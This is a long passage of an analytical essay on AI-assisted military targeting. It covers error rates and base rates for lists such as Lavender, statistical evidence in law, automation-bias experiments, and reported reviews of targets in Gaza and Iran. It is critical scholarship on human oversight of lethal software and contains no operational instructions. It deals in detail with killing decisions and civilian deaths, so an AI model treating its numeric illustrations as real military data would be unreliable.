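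Even a true accuracy figure can be almost meaningless. At the looser threshold, the program classifies 97,840 of the 100,000 people correctly, or about 98%. A program that never listed anyone would score slightly higher, because it would classify all 98,000 civilians correctly.

This complicates the reliability reply. Developers can measure how often a program flags known fighters and clears known civilians, but level 2 information is how often an output such as "fighter" is right in the conditions where the reviewer receives it. To calculate this from the developers' figures, the reviewer also needs the base rate of fighters in that place at that time. An army can only estimate that rate, and it uses the software partly because it does not know who the fighters are.

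### Where the error rate would come from

A system may be reliable without anyone having good reason to think so. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* asks what would justify a physician in trusting a program that predicts sepsis. A hospital can usually check the predictions by waiting to see which patients become ill. An army often cannot wait to check a targeting program's predictions, and its attack may destroy the evidence. If the army then records a dead man as a fighter because the program listed him as one, the program will seem to have been right.

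The examples used for testing have a similar weakness. Someone has to decide which people in the test set really are fighters. If analysts made that judgement from phone records, a test would mainly measure whether the software agrees with the analysts. Past decisions can also distort the data. One hospital program rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care, where better treatment kept more of them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who received that treatment, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthma was harmless could have sent patients home without the care they needed to survive.

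A small test also cannot establish the very low error rates that strike approval would require. Suppose testers try the program from the screening example on 500 known civilians, and it clears them all. A program that wrongly listed 0.6% of civilians would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. At that error rate, the stricter list would contain 588 civilians instead of 98, and a third of its names would be wrong. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the program would have to clear about 3,000 known civilians without a mistake, and those civilians would have to resemble the people the army meant to screen.

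A known error rate may no longer hold when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly gives more weight to cancer risk among patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are, and some may have unnecessary operations. Doctors would struggle to notice, they add, because nobody can tell which removed tumours would never have become dangerous. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

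War changes conditions much faster. Lavender reportedly uses frequent changes of address as a clue, but these become a much weaker sign after a week of bombing, when thousands of families are moving too. If this raised the proportion of civilians that the program listed from 0.1% to 1%, the share of correct names on the stricter list would fall from 92% to 55%. The program would not have changed, and the names would look the same as before.

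The enemy also has a reason to make the program fail. Fighters who learn that phones give them away can stop using them or hand them to relatives. A factory closure may make a hospital's program less accurate, but nobody closes a factory for that purpose. Arthur Holland Michel examines such problems in military decision support in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In its comments on the report, the ICRC warns that deliberate deception can quickly make training data obsolete, and that machine learning can produce errors nobody could have anticipated in testing.

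Holland Michel argues that a subtle change in how data are collected can cause errors. His example, from a 2021 article in Defense One, is a US Air Force targeting program that appeared to be right 90% of the time but was actually right about 25% of the time. The Air Force did discover the problem, but the case is still a reason to test systems in the conditions of use. It is also a reason to doubt the confidence scores that software gives its own outputs, and Holland Michel calls these scores an imperfect measure.

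#### Which group a person belongs to

Suppose an army solves all these problems and establishes that 92% of the names on the stricter list are right. That figure is an average over 1,298 people. If 60 of them are journalists, medics and bakers whose work takes them to enemy bases, and 40 of those 60 are civilians, then only a third of the names in that group are right, compared with about 95% of the other 1,238.

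A reviewer who receives a journalist's name could therefore truthfully say that the program is right for 92% of listed people, for 95% of those in other jobs, or for 33% of those who work around bases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group usually fits the person better but contains fewer cases, which makes the estimate less certain, and a group that matched the journalist in every respect would contain only him.

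Holland Michel reports that SKYNET, a US data analysis system, rated a well-known journalist as highly likely to belong to Al Qaeda because of his location and phone use. It gave him a higher probability than many actual members. Journalists who cover armed groups meet their members and travel to the same places, so a program that is usually right about people who behave this way may still be badly wrong about journalists.

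The reviewer can often reduce the problem by finding out a little about the person, but that means going beyond the error rate to level 3 information. Learning the man's job changed the answer based on the average alone.

#### Who has published the figures

The argument that a known error rate is enough depends on figures that outsiders seldom see. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, says that armies generally disclose little about which systems they use and how those systems work. It notes that Israel has provided little information about how its target generation software in Gaza works. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender came from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, not from an official test report.

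The Australian Army Research Centre describes the same gap for software that labels what a camera sees. The software's supporters assume that the labels will reduce mistakes and improve ethical decisions. The centre found no evidence yet of either effect, but this was partly because little testing had been done, so the labels may still help.

Armies may also have good test results that they keep secret. A reviewer with the right clearance could then have level 2 information that the public lacks, so secrecy alone would not make the decision uninformed. But secrecy would prevent independent experts from checking whether the army used realistic cases, how it decided who the real fighters were, and when it last repeated the test. A reviewer who does not know these things learns very little from being told that a system is "90% accurate".

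### Whether a high probability is enough to attack one person

Even if the 92% figure is sound and the reviewer has no special information about the person, many people would hesitate to kill someone on that basis. A puzzle from the philosophy of law may explain why.

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo that sells 499 admissions but has 1,000 people in the seats. No tickets were issued, so nobody can prove that they paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The chance that he sneaked in is 50.1%, and civil courts normally go by what is more likely than not. Yet it seems wrong to make him pay. Raising the probability does not obviously help. If only 80 people had paid, the chance would be 92%, the same as for a name on the stricter list, and a ruling against him would still seem unfair to the 80 who paid.

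Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the organisers lack evidence with the right causal connection to what this spectator did. If a witness saw him climb the fence, his climbing caused the testimony. The attendance figures have no such connection to him, so a ruling based on them could be correct only by luck.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if it would have been different had the accusation been false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost exactly the same.

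A score such as Christo's lies somewhere between the fence and the attendance figures, because it uses his own calls and movements as well as facts about other people in his town. Suppose he calls his brother, who has joined the opposing force, and delivers bread near its base. If Christo were a civilian, he would do the same things and still score seven, so the score is no more sensitive than the attendance figures. If he instead calls a commander just before each rocket launch, the score is much more sensitive, because a civilian would be unlikely to do that.

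The error rate alone cannot show whether a listed fighter would have been left off the list if he had been a civilian. A defender of the program can point out that it lists only one civilian in a thousand, so it would almost certainly not have listed a typical civilian. But if Christo had been a civilian, he would still have had the same brother and the same delivery round, so that rate may not apply to him. The reviewer would need to know which records produced the score and whether they have an innocent explanation.

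#### Why the kind of evidence might matter

Someone could object that the person under attack cares about being killed by mistake, not about the kind of evidence behind the attack. Witnesses are often wrong, and banning statistical evidence might mean relying on worse evidence. Courts also convict people on DNA evidence, which is largely statistical.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher accept much of this. They think it would be strange for a legal system to give up accuracy just to get philosophically better evidence. Their explanation is about incentives. If courts ruled against spectators based on attendance figures, someone deciding whether to pay would gain little by paying, since the case against him would be the same either way.

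The equivalent in war is the protection civilians get for staying out of the fighting. If an army attacks people because of patterns that also fit bakers and the brothers of fighters, civilians who fit them cannot make themselves safe by refusing to fight. Some might conclude that they have nothing to lose by joining. It would take evidence to know how many would, but losing this protection harms civilians even if none of them join.

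An army may still sometimes attack people as members of a group. The law lets it attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, without evidence that each one poses a threat. A uniform is good evidence of membership because a man who had not joined would not normally be wearing it, so it passes the sensitivity test even if the attacker knows nothing else about him. A pattern in phone records could also pass if almost nobody outside the group could produce it, but the patterns available to software are often much weaker evidence than a uniform.

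The number of names an army approves also matters. Each person on the stricter list has a 92% chance of being a fighter, which may sound high enough to someone considering one name at a time. But a commander who approves all 1,298 names can expect to target about 98 civilians. Each of them would be the target, rather than a bystander whose death the commander had weighed against the value of a target.

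Every army that fights a war knows that it will attack some people by mistake, so expecting such mistakes cannot be enough to forbid fighting. But if a few hours of surveillance could identify most of the 98, a known error rate gives the army a reason to carry out that surveillance and cannot replace it.

### Signature strikes

The United States faced this problem before machine learning became common in targeting. During its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, it attacked some unidentified people because their behaviour matched a "signature", a pattern it associated with militants. These attacks became known as signature strikes, as distinct from personality strikes, in which the attacker has identified a particular person.

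On 17 March 2011, a US drone attack killed about 40 people at a gathering in Datta Khel, in north-western Pakistan. American officials told reporters that the men had behaved like militants. Villagers and Pakistani officials said that most were elders and others who had come to settle a dispute over a mine. From the air, a meeting of militants and a meeting to settle a dispute may look the same, as a base and a home did in Mosul.

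Knowing someone's name is not essential, however. An army does not need the names of soldiers in a trench, and a drone crew that sees a man set up a rocket launcher has good grounds for attacking him. Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar who defends the accuracy of autonomous weapons, discusses signature strikes in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013). He accepts that some signatures, such as planning attacks or transporting weapons, can be enough to make a person a lawful target. He considers others insufficient, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity or associating with known militants.

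A reliabilist might prefer to measure how often each signature is right. That would be useful and would probably support much of Heller's sorting. But for "man of military age" the rate would mostly reflect the base rate in the area. In a district where most men had joined an armed group, the signature might be right more often than not, but a man who had refused to join would have no way of showing it.

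Heller could examine the signatures because people had described them in words. A neural network that scores phone records also responds to patterns of behaviour, but it doesn't list them, so a lawyer cannot strike out the ones that amount to associating with militants, or that would fit a reporter as well as a courier. The program's average error rate may still be low, because most of the people it flags are not reporters.

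## Automation bias and whether reviewers catch errors

The checking premise is that the reviewer cannot supply the missing grounds by independent checking. One possible reason is that the evidence is inadequate, as phone records may not show whether a man is a fighter, however carefully someone reads them. Another is that the reviewer might not look at good evidence that is available, or might look and still accept a wrong output. Psychologists have studied this second problem since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation.

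### How much a reviewer can improve a list

The list in the screening example contained 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so 48% of the people on it were fighters. If a careful reviewer rejects half of the civilians and mistakenly rejects 10% of the fighters, 1,620 fighters and 980 civilians remain, and the share of fighters rises to 62%. If a hurried reviewer rejects 10% of the civilians and 2% of the fighters, 1,764 of each remain, so the share is 50%, hardly better than before.

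| Reviewer | Fighters rejected | Civilians rejected | Fighters left | Civilians left | Names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| Distrustful, rejects names at random | 30% | 30% | 1,260 | 1,372 | 48% |
| Hurried | 2% | 10% | 1,764 | 1,764 | 50% |
| Careful | 10% | 50% | 1,620 | 980 | 62% |
| Exceptionally careful | 10% | 93% | 1,620 | 137 | 92% |

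Like new evidence, a review multiplies the odds that a listed person is a fighter by the share of fighters the reviewer keeps on the list divided by the share of civilians kept. That factor is 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5) for the careful reviewer and about 1.09 for the hurried one. It would have to be about 13 to match the program's stricter threshold, at which 92% of the names were right.

The careful reviewer still spares 980 civilians, which is a good reason to have one. The distrustful reviewer spares 588, but only by approving fewer attacks of every kind. If an army defends its list by saying that a person checks each name, the strength of that defence depends on the two rejection rates, which armies do not usually publish. Experiments give some idea of what they might be.

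### Automation bias and things that resemble it

In *Automation*, the final report of a research project for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction from a machine without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong. In an omission error, someone fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. The analyst who confirmed Christo's score after skimming two posts risked a commission error. Maoz's operator, who sees no hospital on the screen and assumes there is none nearby, makes an omission error. An omission error in strike approval can therefore kill civilians as well as let a fighter escape.

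A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because they expect it to work, particularly when other tasks compete for their time. A drone operator who watches the video less closely because software usually raises the alarm is complacent even on a day when the software makes no mistakes. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

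The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's output despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. Parasuraman and Riley call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it when it would help "disuse." The same person can do both, accepting a program's output on a busy day and ignoring a useful warning on another.

Relying on a computer that performs a task better than a person is not a bias. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. Under the flight manual, pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the correct angle and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch closely.

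Whether a reviewer is sensible to follow a program depends on how good the reviewer's own judgement is. Suppose the question is whether an object is a rocket launcher, the program is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer, looking at a blurred picture, is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the program is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The program is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements, and a reviewer who sides with it is being sensible. If clear video raises the reviewer's accuracy to 95%, the program is right in only about a third of disagreements, and a reviewer who still sides with it shows automation bias.

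Proving automation bias takes more than a single mistake. An experiment has to show that people followed a machine when they had a better source and could have known it was better.

### Students flying with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map never did.

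The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

Relying on the aid was unreasonable because the students knew that another source was infallible. They did not trust the aid blindly, since they estimated that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. But they still followed it most of the times it was wrong.

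The students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions and responded correctly to about 94% of the events that the aid announced correctly. If these rates are loosely applied to the screening example, reviewers would accept about 65% of the civilians and 94% of the fighters. The resulting list would be 57% right, which is between the hurried reviewer's result and the careful reviewer's.

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events in the NASA report, however, students without the aid responded correctly to about 84 and those with it to about 89, because it reminded them of many events they would otherwise have missed. This total counts all errors equally, which is reasonable in a simulator but a poor way to score a list of people to attack.

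Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test on professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply check more and feel more responsible.

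The pilots also tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that were not there. This is a problem for the legal test that requires an officer to state the facts behind a strike. An analyst who accepts that a man is armed because the software labelled him so might later sincerely report having seen a rifle. Someone would have to check the video to find out whether the man had one.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

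Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military task. They taught people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. In each of ten rounds, participants looked at a picture for at most ten seconds and chose an answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

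In the published version of their study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, Horowitz et al. report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make a reviewer more prone to automation bias. But few participants were near the top of the scale of AI experience and knowledge, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

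In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who were 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

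Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views about AI, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. The difference is large, but even the civilians resisted most of the bad advice.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it, but their table seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials if these were included, and the table has 516. Cadets who already agreed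 with the advice had no reason to switch, so Kahn and colleagues would have counted their agreement as a rejection.

Three features of the test make it hard to apply the low rate of automation bias to strike approval. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer normally sees the program's output first. Buçinca and colleagues found in their meal experiment that making people choose first reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, so answering first probably lowered the rate here too. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the advice repeated the mistake, the error remained but did not count as automation bias. The test also could not measure omission errors.

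The civilians also had more reason to accept advice. In the practice rounds they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. Someone who is guessing should usually listen to a source that the researchers call well tested. This cannot be the whole explanation, since practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

The cadets paid more attention to the description of testing than to whether the adviser was a machine. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the source as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it is the right reaction if the description is true. But in the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a targeting program has "undergone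 extensive testing" also has only a description to rely on unless somebody shows them the results.

### Simulated decisions to kill

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran experiments closer to the real decision. Participants had to distinguish enemies from civilians in quickly changing images and decide whether to kill, and then heard the opinion of a robot or a virtual character. This adviser disagreed at random, yet participants reversed most of the decisions it disputed, and their performance became much worse. They were members of the public and the images left them uncertain, so relying on another opinion made some sense, but they had no reason to think this adviser was a good one.

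Serving soldiers seem to react differently. The Carnegie Endowment's report of no automation bias among people approving strikes is based on *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, the researchers built a detailed replica of a targeting decision-support system that an army uses and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

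*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project plan by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, asked whether soldiers would defer to a machine because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they worried about the machine's limits. Shereshevsky (2026) reports the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

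This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. It is much weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because the reported results compare two sources of information, not right and wrong recommendations. A group that approves fewer strikes when software proposes them may behave like the distrustful reviewer in the table, who rejects strikes on fighters and civilians alike. The abstract reports that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging, but not whether the additional approvals were correct.

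Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are studying their decisions, and they have no queue of names to review and no commander asking for more targets. Soldiers who were cautious in an experiment might be less cautious in the third week of a campaign.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read about invented AI-enabled technologies whose features varied at random and rated their trust in each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. For technologies that caused the most civilian deaths, it was 0.47. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold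 accountable.

Lushenko concludes that these results contradict the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. They do contradict it as a claim about attitudes, but the students in the flight simulator also had a fairly low opinion of their aid and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. An officer's stated distrust of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether the officer would catch a wrong name near the end of a long shift.

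### The Patriot shootings and the *Vincennes*

The most often cited field case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery did not receive the Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both men on the aircraft. In the other case, the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

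On the face of it, the Tornado case was a commission error, because the crew accepted a wrong output and acted on it. An aircraft returning home does not fly like a missile attacking a radar, and a crew with the time and training to compare the track with the known return routes might have noticed the error.

But the crew thought a missile was heading for them, and waiting could have been fatal. They also had few sources of information outside the same system. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later examined Patriot's performance in the war and found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that crews had trained to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an army's procedures tell people to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organisation's fault, not a bias in the operator.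 A crew that follows such training may look exactly like one with automation bias.

The distinction affects what an army should change. Warning operators about automation bias would do little if the procedure still tells them to accept the classification. It would also do little if operators do not know the system's weaknesses, which was Kwik and van Engers's complaint. A crew that has never heard that the system can confuse an aircraft with a missile has no particular reason to doubt it.

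The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 may be a case of the opposite error, too little trust in the machine. Kahn and colleagues say that the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. If this account is right, a crew that trusted the system more would have let the airliner pass. Wood instead blames the crew's overconfidence in the system, along with poor cooperation.

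Both accounts may be partly true, because a crew can trust a combat system too much in general and still ignore the one output that should have stopped them. Investigators who already know what happened can easily find either bias, so experiments deserve more weight. In an experiment, the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong and count every case, including those in which people caught the mistake.

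### How far the experiments apply to reviewers

Most participants in these studies were not soldiers, so a defender of human review can fairly object that trained people do better, as the cadets did. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. In a 2023 study of mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues found that a program's wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

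These findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain their results, but they admit they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and took the test three years after the civilians. They were also more likely to be studying science or engineering. Any of these differences might account for part of the gap.

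No lives were at stake in the experiments, so the participants had less reason to take care than a real reviewer. The Israeli results support this objection, since they suggest that people become more cautious as the harm to civilians rises. But real stakes can also push a reviewer towards approval, through a fear that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Christo's analyst believed that a rocket attack was imminent, and rejecting his name might have led to deaths on the analyst's own side.

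How often the program is wrong also matters. In the aircraft test, half of the advice was wrong, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If an army improves its program, reviewers may therefore check the advice less carefully, and the few remaining mistakes may be the hardest to catch.

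Reviewers using the list that is 48% right would learn that the program is unreliable only if they found out which names were wrong. A student who presses the wrong button in a simulator can see the gauge a moment later, but a reviewer gets no such correction if the army counts everyone it kills from the list as a fighter. Reviewers could then accept poor software as uncritically as people accept excellent software in the laboratory.

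Alberdi et al. (2009) argue, from research on computer alerts that includes a case study in health care, that the word "over-reliance" may be misleading. When a computer fails to flag a problem, people may miss it for several reasons, and more training, the usual response, does not address all of them. Laboratory work on commission errors suggests three ways a person can come to follow a wrong output. Suppose Christo's file includes a note that he delivers bread to the base. One analyst never opens the page. Another reads the note but gives it little weight because the score is high. A third looks at the note without taking it in. More time would help the first analyst and perhaps the third, but the second already had the evidence and discounted it.

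The type of task probably matters as much as the type of person. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. But when the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone. People who judge images better than the program can often tell when to overrule it, but those who know less than it does mostly add noise.

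This suggests that the same officer could review one system well but be useless at reviewing another. People are very good at checking whether a box drawn on a clear daylight image contains a truck. Few would do better than chance at deciding from 40,000 phone records whether a stranger belongs to an armed group, and an officer who overrules the program on that question may well be wrong more often than the program.

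### Whether reviewers cannot check or often do not

The experiments show that people can catch a machine's errors but often fail to use the evidence in front of them once the machine has given them an answer. The students who flew without an aid noticed nearly all of the six events that the aided students often missed, so the gauges were readable. The cadets rejected most wrong advice, and did so within seconds. How often people fail to use the evidence varies a great deal with the task, the person and the conditions of work.

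That is much better evidence for the weak claim, that opaque outputs do not currently inform decisions, than for the strong one. The army partly controls how many names each reviewer must handle. An army that gives two people one week to check the 3,760 names in the screening example has chosen not to check most of them, and it cannot then claim that human psychology made checking impossible.

The experiments do not cover an important exception, in which the evidence reviewers have may not reveal the right answer. Participants could find the right answer by reading a gauge in the flight simulator, and by looking at the plane's shape in the easier aircraft rounds. The published results do not show whether trained analysts can pick out the civilians on a list drawn from phone calls, contacts and movements. If the records look the same for a baker and a fighter, a reviewer with unlimited time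 and no automation bias would still need other evidence to tell them apart.

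## How targets were approved in Gaza and Iran

The experiments cannot show how much time and evidence armies give their reviewers in a real campaign. Reporting on the wars in Gaza and Iran gives some idea, but most details come from officers and officials who spoke anonymously, and the armies' own statements contain few figures.

A strike on the wrong person or building can have several causes. The model may be so opaque that the reviewer can't see how weak its conclusion is. The data may be out of date, the rules may allow strikes on thin evidence or with many civilians nearby, or the reviewer may be in a hurry. Only the first of these causes supports the opacity premise. One way to separate it from the others is to ask whether the strike would still have gone ahead if the army had used a readable formula, like the five-factor one for Christo's score.

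### What officers said about Lavender

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary (2024), the program scored people from 1 to 100 and listed about 37,000 as suspected militants. Fortune could not verify this. In the text archived by the AI Incident Database, the officers say the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. The program also marked people's homes for possible air strikes, so the 37,000 figure counts possible targets rather than attacks.

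The officers also said, in a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. The widely repeated figure of 20 seconds per name comes from the same passage. It appears to rest on one officer's description of their own routine, so it is not an average for the army.

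If Lavender was wrong about one in ten of the people it listed, as the officers said, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. The 20-second check mostly established that the target was male. If 200 of the 3,700 were women, rejecting them would raise the share of correct names from 90% to 90.5%.

Checking everyone on the list for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten people could finish in three working days. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for 100 people. That is a lot of skilled work, but the army did not have to attack everyone on the list at once. The officers therefore seem to be describing a choice about how much to check more than a limit on what people could check.

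A readable formula would probably not have helped much. An officer with 20 seconds cannot redo a long sum, and an army that does not ask its officers to open the raw intelligence is unlikely to ask them to examine a formula.

But opacity may have mattered in another way because, according to the officers, the army treated Lavender's results as though a person had made the decision. A colleague who quickly checks a name that an analyst put on a list can at least assume that the analyst knows the grounds, as the lawyer who wrote the sealed note did. If an opaque program listed the name and the check is quick, there may be nobody in the chain who knows the grounds.

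The testimony also doesn't show whether a patient reviewer would have spotted the 3,700 errors in the raw intelligence, since the officers seem to have rarely tried.

### Homes and buildings

The officers also described mistakes that could have happened even if every name on the list had been right. An article in The Conversation reports that the army used a program called Where's Daddy? to learn when a listed person returned home, often to his family. According to a summary by IMEMC, a Palestinian news site, the army raised the number of civilians officers could accept killing in an attack on one person, and it dropped unguided bombs on the homes. The site also reports that software miscounted the civilians in some households, and that the man was sometimes absent because officers had not checked in real time.

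Commanders choose the limit on civilian deaths and can read it, so more transparent software would not change it. If a man goes out again after the alert, the problem is stale data. It is harder to tell whether opacity caused the household miscounts, since an opaque model could produce a wrong number, but so could a simple sum based on old records.

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, reports that Gospel generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to identify around 50 a year. That is an increase from about one target a week to up to 700. If a team that used to spend a 40-hour week on each target had to handle 700 in the same time, each would get less than four minutes.

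The comparison exaggerates the loss of scrutiny. Much of the old work must have gone into finding the building, which the software now does, and the army may have added reviewers. Still, The Conversation cites an officer who thought it unfeasible for people to review every target the software produced.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote on social media that Lavender is a database to help analysts, not a list of people the army may attack (UPI, 2024). He added that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

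A longer IDF statement (2024, last updated October 2026) describes the review step by step. Gospel suggests a building to an analyst, who independently examines the basis for the suggestion, using the sources behind it and, where relevant, others. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Officers from other professions add their assessments, and an operational commander decides after an individual estimate of the harm to civilians. Neither a suggestion from Gospel nor a person's presence in Lavender can be the sole basis for a target.

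If the army works this way, its reviewers have level 3 information about each target, and the checking premise is false for these systems. But the statement describes what the rules require and gives no review times, error rates or rejection rates, so it cannot show that the officers who spoke to +972 were wrong about what they did.

Both accounts can be partly true, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds. A standing procedure can require an independent examination that officers in a busy headquarters skip. The accounts do conflict over whether the software scores people and whether the army required anyone to check the software's choices in the first weeks. A commander might have waived the procedure, but the IDF does not acknowledge this.

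UPI found the distinction between a database and a target list unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, and a database of suspected members becomes a target list if officers treat it as one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, considers the possibility that the tools only find correlations in existing records. It argues that a system that creates targets would still be decision support.

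Cross-referencing can also introduce errors. If software wrongly links a fighter's phone to a baker's name, an analyst who reads the baker's file will find genuine calls to commanders that the baker never made. The IDF says that its tools generate no new intelligence, but a link between two records is a new claim, and the analyst has to check it against evidence outside the file the software assembled.

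Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI suggests that the short checks, if they happened as described, came from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The fullest early account of the software they used is *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. While US planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system, and two people familiar with its use said that using Claude with Maven had sped up the campaign. The article does not separate Claude's role from the rest of Maven's, and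 Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

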